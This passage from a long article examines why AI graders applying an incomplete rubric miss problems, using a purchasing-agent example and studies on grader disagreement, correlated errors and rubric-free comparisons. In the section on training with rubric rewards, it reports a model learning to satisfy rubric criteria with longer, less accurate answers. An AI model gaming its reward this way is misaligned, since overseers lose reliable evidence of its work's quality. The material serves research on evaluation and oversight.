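New labels might not reveal the gap. Suppose the company adds some of the new contracts to its calibration set and has people mark the six items on each. They correctly mark all six as met, and the grader agrees, so the disagreement rate on these contracts is zero. The exchangeability assumption and the guarantee both hold, but the company keeps approving contracts that it should refuse.

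A grader's confidence applies only to its answer to the question it was given. If the question is whether the agent compared at least three offers, and the agent compared four, the grader can be nearly certain. A better grader would be even more certain. Low confidence is useful evidence of vague wording, missing documents or a hard judgment, but the carton contract involves none of these.

Jung and colleagues' cascade tended to abstain on cases where people disagreed with one another. On average, 81.5 percent of human raters sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2 percent on the cases it accepted. But purchasing managers would probably not disagree much about the carton contract, since most would refuse it.

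Agreement with people is also poor evidence that a rubric is complete. Pan and colleagues, who built TradeoffBench, point out that a grader can match a human's choice even when the rubric doesn't determine a choice, and that a verdict can follow from the rubric and still contradict the human. In the MultiPref comparisons, people's own scores on the criteria contradicted their overall choice only 0.6 percent of the time. When the researchers substituted the average of other people's scores and kept the same rule for picking a winner, this rose to 28.8 percent. It therefore matters whose verdicts go into a calibration set and what question those people answered.

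### When overall human verdicts help

The obvious reply is to ask people a broader question. In the worked example, the purchasing manager decided whether to approve each purchase instead of marking items. Those decisions can reflect anything the manager cares about, whether or not the rubric lists it. If the grader confidently approves purchases that the manager rejects, the disagreement rate goes up.

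This is a good reply for concerns that come up repeatedly in the calibration set. Suppose 10 of the 200 accepted verdicts had been on contracts with changeable terms, all of which the manager refused. With 6 percent disagreement on the other 190, there would be about 21 disagreements in total. The upper bound would be about 0.138, and the cutoff would fail. A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, since it would remove low-confidence verdicts on ordinary purchases and keep the high-confidence verdicts on the contracts. The company would learn that it can't trust the grader at any cutoff, but not why. Someone reading the 21 disagreements would find the same clause in ten of them and could write the missing rubric item.

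Simulated annotators might do better, because the examples in the prompt could include some of the manager's refusals. The model might then give refusal a higher probability and approve the next such contract with less confidence. Jung and colleagues didn't test this, and it would depend on which examples the prompts contain. With five prompts of five randomly chosen examples each, the chance of including at least one such contract is 72 percent if these contracts make up 5 percent of past purchases, but only 12 percent if they make up 0.5 percent.

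The upper bound can also fail to reveal rare concerns. If one purchase in 200 raises a particular concern, a random calibration set of 200 has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. If the set contains one example, the company has 13 disagreements instead of 12, and the bound rises from 0.088 to 0.093, which still passes. The set contains no precedent for the first contract that lets a supplier's agent rewrite the terms.

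## Disagreement and shared error among graders

When no past case resembles a new one, a company can still have several graders judge it and see whether they agree. Machine learning researchers have used a version of this idea, called query by committee, since 1992. They train several models on the same examples, test them on new ones, and have a person label the new examples the models disagree on most, because the training examples evidently didn't determine the right labels. Similarly, if graders using the same rubric reach different verdicts, the rubric may not settle the case.

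### Why a missing criterion might split graders

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares people who label AI answers with judges who apply the law. The labelers choose the better of two answers using a list of principles. Each principle supports one answer, supports the other, or doesn't distinguish between them. If the principles conflict, or if none of them distinguishes between the answers, the labeler has to decide. In the paper's example, a tired user who has trouble concentrating asks for health advice. Labelers who rank accuracy, referral to a doctor and reassurance differently will prefer different replies.

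The same could happen with the cartons. Suppose two suppliers' offers score equally on all six rubric items, but one contract lets the supplier's agent change the terms and the other doesn't. The rubric gives no reason to prefer either. If the graders must pick one, a cautious grader will choose the fixed terms, while a grader that values flexibility may choose the other contract. The purchasing staff would see the split and could ask what caused it.

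Graders split like this only if the task leaves room for their own priorities and those priorities differ. A grader that marks six items as met or unmet never has to choose between fixed and changeable terms. AI graders can also share priorities. For example, Pan and colleagues found that the stable but unsupported choices of five models in TradeoffBench all followed the same majority rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a verdict on an indeterminate case imposes the model's own values, while the result appears to follow from the rubric. If all the graders have similar values, their verdicts will not show that this has happened.

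A gap can also exist where the listed principles agree. The carton contract beat the fixed-terms purchase from the second-ranked supplier because only the contract met the reasoning item, and no other item favored that purchase. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against principles that all agree, so by their measure a purchasing manager's refusal of the contract would be arbitrary.

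Researchers compared two collections of human choices between AI answers against 21 general principles, with GPT-4o judging which answer each principle favored. When the principles agreed, people chose against them 28.9 percent of the time in one collection and 14.4 percent in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. But the labelers hadn't worked from these 21 principles, and some labelers may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list.

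### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be misleadingly high. Two graders who each approve 90 percent of purchases at random will agree 82 percent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A chance-corrected coefficient called kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more graders. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, can treat a large difference in scores as worse than a small one. Kappa and alpha both fall below zero when graders disagree more than they would by chance.

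Kappa and alpha measure agreement across a whole set of cases. To flag a single case, a company needs a measure such as the standard deviation of the scores that different graders gave that case. The company also needs to know how often each grader changes its score when it grades the same case again. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had AI graders score the same news summaries three times. GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in 24.6 percent of the comparisons between two runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5's differed in only 2.2 percent. A disagreement between those two graders could easily result from Luna's inconsistency.

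All these measures would miss a case that leaves every grader equally unsure. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) deals with this by asking each rater whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. In the paper's example, students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. The rule neither prohibits this nor clearly permits it.

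Write *q* = 1 if a rater says the policy permits the case and *q*′ = 1 if the rater says it prohibits the case, and 0 otherwise. The rater's judgment is

$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}$$

so a rater who answers no to both questions gets 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all ℓ raters, the disagreement score is

$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the raters' judgments. The first term on the right measures the raters' own indecision, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. If half the raters say "permitted" and half say "prohibited", *d* is 1 and all of it comes from the second term. If every rater answers no to both questions, *d* is also 1, but all of it comes from the first.

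This could work well for the carton contract. If asked whether the rubric permits a supplier to change prices after signing, and whether it prohibits this, a careful grader would answer no to both. The score would then reach its maximum even though the graders all gave the same answers. But somebody has to ask about changes after signing. Dong and colleagues generate test cases by giving a model two alternative policies and asking it for a case that complies with one and violates the other. The purchasing staff have only one rubric, so they would first need a second version that differed in the right way.

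Disagreement can also arise among the models being graded, not only among the graders. Five purchasing agents given the same order might sign five different contracts, and three graders reading one of those contracts might reach different verdicts. Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other, and the largest study of the subject measured both.

### A stress test of OpenAI's model specification

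A model specification sets out how a company's AI models should behave, and graders can use it as a rubric for the models' answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's specification by finding requests that different models handled differently.

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three AI models write requests in which an answer must trade one value against the other. They then had variants written in which the user already leans toward one side. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Following that instruction would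 conflict with giving good business advice. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and the researchers used this scale to score the real answers. If $r_i^v$ is model *i*'s score on value *v*, the disagreement among a set of models *M* on request *x* is

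$$D(x,M) = \max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}} \text{STD}\left(\{r_i^v\}_{i\in M}\right)$$

*D* is the larger of the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 on the first value and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on the second. The standard deviations are 1.83 and 0.89, so *D* is 1.83. Zhang and colleagues counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the full specification and judged the answers from OpenAI's five models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer was flagged if a majority judged it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for random samples of 1,000 requests from each group.

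| Requests | All five answers passed | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers also sorted the requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. The graders flagged all five answers for 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7 percent of those with the least. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. For example, some requests seek information that has legitimate research uses but could also be dangerous. Helping may violate the safety rules, and refusing violates the principle "assume best intentions".

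This is good evidence that disagreement among models can help reviewers find conflicts in a specification. It is much weaker evidence that disagreement reveals missing criteria, because the researchers designed the requests to set values against each other. Over 90 percent of the high-disagreement requests had at least one answer that passed. The result also depends heavily on the graders. Counting an answer as flagged if any one of them objected raises the 9.7 percent to 49.4 percent.

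### Different answers that all pass

A missing criterion should usually have the opposite effect, with the models giving different answers that all pass. Zhang and colleagues describe a user in a dangerous situation who asks how to build weapons for self-defense from household items. Every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others only refused, but the graders found all the answers compliant. The specification had no rule that distinguished more helpful refusals from less helpful ones.

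The company could use the same pattern to look for gaps in its purchasing rubric by giving one order to several agents and comparing the purchases that earn full marks. If some agents signed contracts with changeable terms and others insisted on fixed ones, a person comparing the contracts would soon find the clause. Hasanbeig and colleagues' spreadsheet example works the same way.

Many differences between passing answers don't matter, and agents may agree on the wrong choice. If every agent takes the cheapest offer, they will all sign the carton contract. In the stress test, all OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The graders flagged every refusal because, under the specification, models should present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Low disagreement among the models hid this problem.

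The three graders also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, the pairs of graders agreed 68, 72 and 77 percent of the time, averaging about 72 percent. The graders flagged about 40 percent of the answers on average, so chance agreement would be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which is usually considered moderate agreement.

After checking examples, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than carelessness. In one example, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the model's curriculum because everything in it was accurate, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it as unreliable because it left out two well-established theories. The specification requires accuracy but doesn't say whether a deliberate omission violates that requirement.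 A reviewer who read both explanations could add a sentence to the specification to settle this.

### A split among bar examiners

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) shows a similar split among human experts grading the Thai bar exam. Three qualified examiners, who had written the questions and model answers, graded the same 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions. All three used the official grading rules, which combine the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning.

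The examiners agreed well on two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75, but not on the other, where alpha was −0.34. Three answers to that question reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a section of the law that is decisive in the model answer. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which category applies when the decisive section is missing.

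| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Random error would probably not put the same examiner far below the others all three times. Examiner A evidently thought the missing section ruined the reasoning, and the other two didn't. Alpha for the other twelve answers was 0.73.

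Averaging the scores would hide the dispute. The first answer's average, 5.3, falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, although one examiner considered the reasoning unusable and the other two considered it good. Reporting the standard deviation, about 3.1 on a ten-point scale, beside the average would reveal the disagreement.

The AI graders did not reproduce this split. Of 26 models, 22 had average scores on the three answers in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and three fell in the middle. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, and its scores were inconsistent (0.5, 1 and 5.5). A company that replaced the examiners with several AI graders would have seen much less disagreement and might have concluded that the rules were clear. Choosing the AI grader that best matched the examiners' average would have made the disagreement even harder to see, because it would favor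 models that score like the majority.

The evidence comes from three answers to one question, and only one examiner took the strict view. The fault is also closer to a vague criterion than to a coverage gap, because the grading rules address the quality of reasoning but don't define the categories well enough for this case. The carton rubric, by contrast, has no item about control, so examiners who followed it literally would have nothing to interpret differently.

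### Rewriting the items that graders dispute

If disagreement reveals which items are unclear, rewriting those items should help. Han and Kim tested this on AI-generated news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot replies that already had human ratings. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation, but kept them in their own records rather than an outside registry.

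Their procedure first broke the rubrics into 75 narrow items. Five AI graders applied the items to a fifth of the data, and the researchers ranked the items by how often pairs of graders disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5, which never saw the human ratings, then rewrote the most disputed items after seeing the cases that had split the graders and the reasons they gave. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of the remaining items.

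On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed items raised the graders' agreement with each other, measured by alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other items had almost no effect, so the procedure had found real differences in interpretation. But the graders' agreement with the human experts did not improve (a change of −0.007, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Neither kind of agreement clearly changed on the other two datasets, partly because the procedure rewrote items that applied to only 15 percent of the medical cases.

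The likely explanation is that disagreement shows where an item has several readings but not which one people intended. The editing model had to choose one, and once the item stated it clearly, the graders followed it, whether or not the experts would have. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear items and a small number of human ratings to decide how to fix them.

Rewriting existing items can't supply a missing one. Han and Kim told the editor not to add new concepts, so it could clarify "state what the company needs" but not add a requirement about control over later terms. Their procedure also selects only items on which graders disagree, so it selects nothing if all the graders mark the carton contract as meeting all six items.

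The procedure could even remove the only sign of the gap. Suppose one grader in five reads the frame item too broadly and fails the contract on it. The editor sees that "frame" is disputed, reads the graders' reasons, and specifies that the item covers only need, date and budget. This clarification is faithful to what the purchasing staff wrote, but afterward all five graders approve the contract. Buyl and colleagues expect a similar effect when developers make principles more specific, with fewer conflicts but more cases on which every principle is indifferent.

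### When all the graders make the same mistake

Agreement among graders is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether they do by comparing ordinary language models with decision models, which choose among fixed options without writing an explanation. The two work so differently that one might expect them to make mistakes on different cases.

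The researchers gave the same criterion texts to three inexpensive language models and to Jev, a commercial decision model. The 5,003 judgments covered essays, chatbot replies, medical advice and other work that people had already rated. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets that used graded scales, 84 in all. The language models made 252 judgments on these cases and gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of them (96.0 percent).

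Language models would repeat some of Jev's wrong ratings by chance. A model that often rates essays too low will sometimes match Jev's low rating without any special connection between their errors. For each of Jev's errors, the researchers therefore measured how often each model gave the same wrong rating on other cases with the same criterion and human rating. If the errors were independent given the criterion and human rating, 50.3 percent of the models' judgments would have repeated Jev's.

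More expensive models from the same companies did hardly better, repeating 94.8 percent of the errors. Taking the median of the graders' verdicts never clearly beat the best single grader, and passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to a language model added little accuracy. The language models also repeated 86.5 percent of the most confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9 percent.

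### Errors that come from the criterion text

The criteria probably caused some of these shared errors. One item covered whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a fact the chatbot had received. In 18 cases there was no such fact. The human raters marked the item as met in all 18, unanimously in 17, while Jev marked it unmet in 16. In one case the researchers quote, all the AI graders chose "unmet", and Gemini's stated reason was that there was no fact to use. That reading is reasonable, but the human raters evidently had a rule for this situation that the item's text does not include. The 18 cases came from only three conversations, so the exact counts mean little.

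For another item, graders rated how interesting a reply was on a three-level scale, with identical wording for two collections of conversations. Human raters gave the top level in 59.4 percent of ratings for one collection and 34.7 percent for the other, apparently because they compared replies with others in the same collection. The AI graders' scores were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on the first collection but at most 0.31 too low on the second. The AI graders had only the item's wording, which didn't mention this comparison.

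In both examples, the graders' "errors" are departures from an unwritten standard that people applied. The carton contract has the same problem, because every grader receives the same six items. Adding graders reduces mistakes that differ from one grader to the next, but can't correct an omission in the text they all read.

The rubric's text does not fully explain the shared errors. The researchers worked out the unwritten standards only after looking at the errors, and they say shared training data or a reluctance to give top marks could also contribute. On essays by English learners, Jev and two of the three language models matched the human rating about 13 to 15 percent of the time, mostly because they scored too low. Given the same level descriptions, the Decider matched it 51.0 percent of the time in one of its modes, about as often as two human raters matched each other. So graders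 that read the same incomplete text can still differ, although nobody knows why the Decider did so well here.

### How many independent opinions a panel provides

The number of graders on a panel can give a false impression of how much evidence their agreement provides. A common correction uses the correlation between the graders' errors. If *k* graders have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent graders that would provide equivalent evidence is

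$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With no correlation, nine graders count as nine. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers. On each of 1,000 items, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent graders. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

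All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right for 290 of them (90.9 percent). If the models had made independent errors, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8 percent. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or combining them with other established methods, recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

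Other panels have shown the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models with downloadable weights provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders, even when all ten agreed.

These figures are averages over many cases, and a coverage gap can be worse. On contracts like the one for cartons, graders that follow the rubric will all be wrong, so using twenty graders is no better than using one.

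### Whether more varied graders help

Using models from different developers reduces shared error somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families. By the formula above, nine graders from one family would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent graders, and nine from different families to about 2.4. Changing only the prompt helped less than adding a new family.

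Human graders vary more in their judgments than AI graders do. Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three datasets, roughly twice the figures for the models. One of only three Thai examiners took a position that none of the 26 AI graders consistently shared. But people who mark only the same six items will still pass the carton contract. Their wider knowledge helps only if the task lets them use it, such as by asking for an overall verdict or including the extra question about matters that no item covers.

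Different instructions might help more if they changed what each grader looks for instead of just rewording the task. Dong and colleagues simulate raters with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Telling a model only to adopt an identity produced little variety, so they first have it write a short paragraph about that person's values and concerns, then include the paragraph when asking for judgments. In one policy area, university speech rules, the resulting ambiguity scores correlated substantially with scores from real people.

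For the carton contract, the company could simulate a warehouse manager, an accountant and a lawyer who handles supply disputes. The lawyer is the most likely to object to a supplier's agent changing the terms, but somebody has to think of including one. Also, Dong and colleagues tested their method as a measure of ambiguity, not as a way to find missing criteria.

Agreement or disagreement among graders can therefore occur whether or not the rubric covers the case:

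| | Graders agree | Graders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **The rubric covers the case** | **Cause:** The items address what matters, and the evidence is clear. **Example:** Every grader approves a one-off carton purchase on fixed terms. | **Cause:** An item is vague, or a grader makes a mistake. **Example:** One grader accepts a price 8 percent above the market as "reasonable" and another rejects it. |
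| **The rubric does not cover the case** | **Cause:** Every grader correctly applies items that omit what matters. **Example:** Every grader gives the twelve-month carton contract six out of six. | **Cause:** Some graders stretch an item or use their own priorities. **Example:** One grader fails the same contract on the frame item and the others pass it. |

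## Comparing rubric scores with judgments made without the rubric

Graders who all use the same incomplete rubric may make the same mistake. One way to catch this is to have them judge the same work twice, once against the rubric and once by giving only an overall verdict, known as a rubric-free judgment. The company then flags any case where a grader's preference reverses, such as a purchase that scores six out of six on the rubric but that the grader would refuse without it.

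If the same graders make both judgments, a difference between the two can't be due to graders having different standards. The graders should make the judgments in separate sessions, so that neither judgment influences the other.

### What a reversal can mean

A reversal can have causes other than a missing criterion. The grader may have misapplied an item, or the overall verdict may be wrong. Weights can also cause a reversal even when the list of criteria is complete. In the travel example from Pan and colleagues, the winner depends on whether detail or brevity counts for more.

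The company can start with reversals in which one option did at least as well as the other on every item and better on at least one. Weights can't explain these reversals, because no set of positive weights could make the other option win. In the HUMAINE data, people chose against such a clear winner 0.9 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues also added partial rules for trading off the criteria. These rules settled some of the remaining comparisons, but people disagreed with 3.9 percent of the results, about four times the rate for clear winners.

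The carton contract scores at least as high as the fixed-terms purchase from the second-ranked supplier on every criterion, and higher on at least one. If a grader without the rubric prefers the fixed-terms purchase, the rubric's weights can't explain the disagreement.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Mahmoud and colleagues found reversals on a large scale. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, using rubric scores as the reward. The training sets had 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92 percent of criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

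The researchers made two comparisons to separate grader error from faults in the rubrics. First, the panel regraded the answers with the same rubrics. The whole panel rejected a growing share, by weight, of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited during training. That share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

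Second, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 medical questions from the strong-grader run. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

The panel's ratings, made without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed. The last column gives the change in score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose physician-written rubrics were not used in the training.

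| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The panel's overall rating of the trained model's HealthBench answers fell, but the model's score by HealthBench's own rubrics rose from about 0.21 to 0.31. Checking the answers against a second rubric would therefore not have revealed the decline.

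Training with a stronger grader reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons made without the rubric.

The "rubric-free" judges did not see the rubric for each question, but their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table and described the scale for each. It also included an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it may have strengthened the preference for the original model compared with a plain request for the better answer. The researchers also checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, so we don't know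 how often doctors would agree with its overall verdicts.

### What the rubrics rewarded

The likely explanation is that the rubrics put far more weight on what an answer includes than on its faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the grader had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a list of at least three symptoms, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalize faults, such as false medical statements, carried 8.6 percent. The rest fit neither group. This imbalance makes sense because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

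The trained model improved on the more heavily weighted criteria. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers also tracked the answers to individual questions through training. As the answers to a question met more presence criteria, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01), so longer answers apparently had more errors because they made more claims.

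All this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not retrain the model with more balanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear, and they trained each version only once. HealthBench offers some support, since its rubrics give faults 22.5 percent of the weight and reversals were less than half as common there, but its questions also differ in other ways.

Missing criteria may not be the only cause either. Some of the rubrics had an item about false statements, so part of the problem was that accuracy carried too little weight.

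### From a test set to a single case

Mahmoud and colleagues used the comparison to evaluate a whole training run, and their counts suggest that it would work poorly for flagging individual answers for review. On 432 questions, the panel's majority picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of them (70.4 percent), it preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't. Flagging that many cases would give reviewers little idea where to start.

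The rubric verdict on a question also barely predicted which model the panel preferred without the rubric. The panel preferred the original model on 82 percent of the questions where the trained model had won by the rubric, and on 86 percent of those where it had lost. Because training had changed most of the answers in the same direction, the reversals are good evidence that the rubrics as a group rewarded the wrong things, but they don't show which individual rubrics had a serious omission.

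A company grading ordinary purchases should see far fewer reversals if nobody has trained its agent to maximize the rubric score. Each reversal might then be worth reading, but the medical results can't show how many would be coverage gaps.

### Matching criticisms to criteria

A reversal shows that something is wrong. To look for the cause, the company can ask the rubric-free grader for specific criticisms and compare each one with the rubric. If a criticism matches an item that the grader using the rubric marked as met, that grader may have made a mistake. If it matches an item marked as unmet, the score already reflects it. If it matches no item, the rubric may have a coverage gap. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* similarly distinguishes errors in choosing criteria from errors in judging whether they are met.

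Rubricon, the rubric-writing system from Tkachenko and colleagues, includes an automatic version of this procedure, called negative probing. One model reads the rubric and writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion, for example by being vague wherever the rubric allows it. A reviewer model, given only the question and that answer, then lists concrete defects. Finally, a model compares the list with the rubric and writes new criteria for defects the rubric doesn't cover.

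In the final step, the model discards criticisms that are vague, purely about style, outside the scope of the question, or impossible to grade objectively. It splits any that combine several requirements. It drops or downgrades a proposed criterion if a correct answer that took a different approach could fail it. It also rejects or rewords demands for names or figures that aren't in the prompt, derivable from it, or common knowledge, because a grader that only checks whether they are present would reward invented ones. Each new criterion must also catch the same fault in other weak answers.

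A second procedure, completeness probing, starts from an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric and looks for what a good answer would still need.

In one example, a user asks whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, is available in a rural Nigerian village. The draft rubric had 19 criteria, and negative probing added three. One of the new criteria covered warning signs that call for urgent care, such as difficulty breathing. Another said that untrained people should not inject lidocaine bought from a pharmacy, but one of the original 19 already largely covered this, so the matching step evidently misses some near-duplicates.

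The two procedures together produced most of Rubricon's first-round improvement. Negative probing raised average agreement with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, and completeness probing raised it to 0.395. Removing misleading criteria brought it to 0.408, and a second round of additions and removals brought it to 0.428. Probing helped more on finance and law questions, where agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.486, than on everyday consumer questions, where it rose from 0.368 to 0.376.

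The source of the criticisms also matters. When Tkachenko and colleagues instead had a model find flaws by comparing answers with an expert's answer, the model tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements.

The removal step could hinder a search for rare gaps. It deletes a criterion if weaker models pass it over 10 percentage points more often than stronger ones, or if a model judges that an evasive answer could pass it. The second rule mainly affects prohibitions, since an answer with no substance passes them automatically. In an example about a severe peanut allergy, all seven deleted criteria began with "Does not", and agreement with the physicians' rubric rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

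Yet the medical rubrics had few criteria that penalize faults. An item such as "the contract does not let the supplier change the terms" would also look useless in a sample of one-off purchases, because every contract would pass it. Rubricon's instructions allow an exception for necessary safety criteria and call for positive rewording. The purchasing staff could, for example, require a clause under which both sides must approve any change.

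### Comparing answers during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for gaps throughout training, because a model can develop faults that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. Before each update, their system compares eight pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair comes from the current model, and the other from either the original model or the version just before the current one. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It must base every criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. The system then merges duplicates and adds about eight new criteria to the rubric, where they count toward the reward.

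For example, a rubric awards 9 points to an answer about testing for carbon dioxide if it mentions that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, while the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. A grader comparing the two directly can tell that the first is better, even though their rubric scores are the same.

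The researchers trained the same small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a comparison model. GPQA-Diamond measures accuracy on difficult science questions, and the results in its column come from separate training with science rubrics.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
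|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Rubric-free score from 1 to 10 | 42.2% | 51.0% | 34.5% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Human rubrics plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| Human rubrics plus comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

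Comparing two answers worked better than examining one at a time, but some of the AlpacaEval gain probably came from longer answers. When the test was corrected for length, adding comparisons with the previous version raised the result only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much missing criteria can misdirect training. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the model would change if the reward included every criterion that matters, and $g_R$ the direction under the actual rubric. Then

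$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

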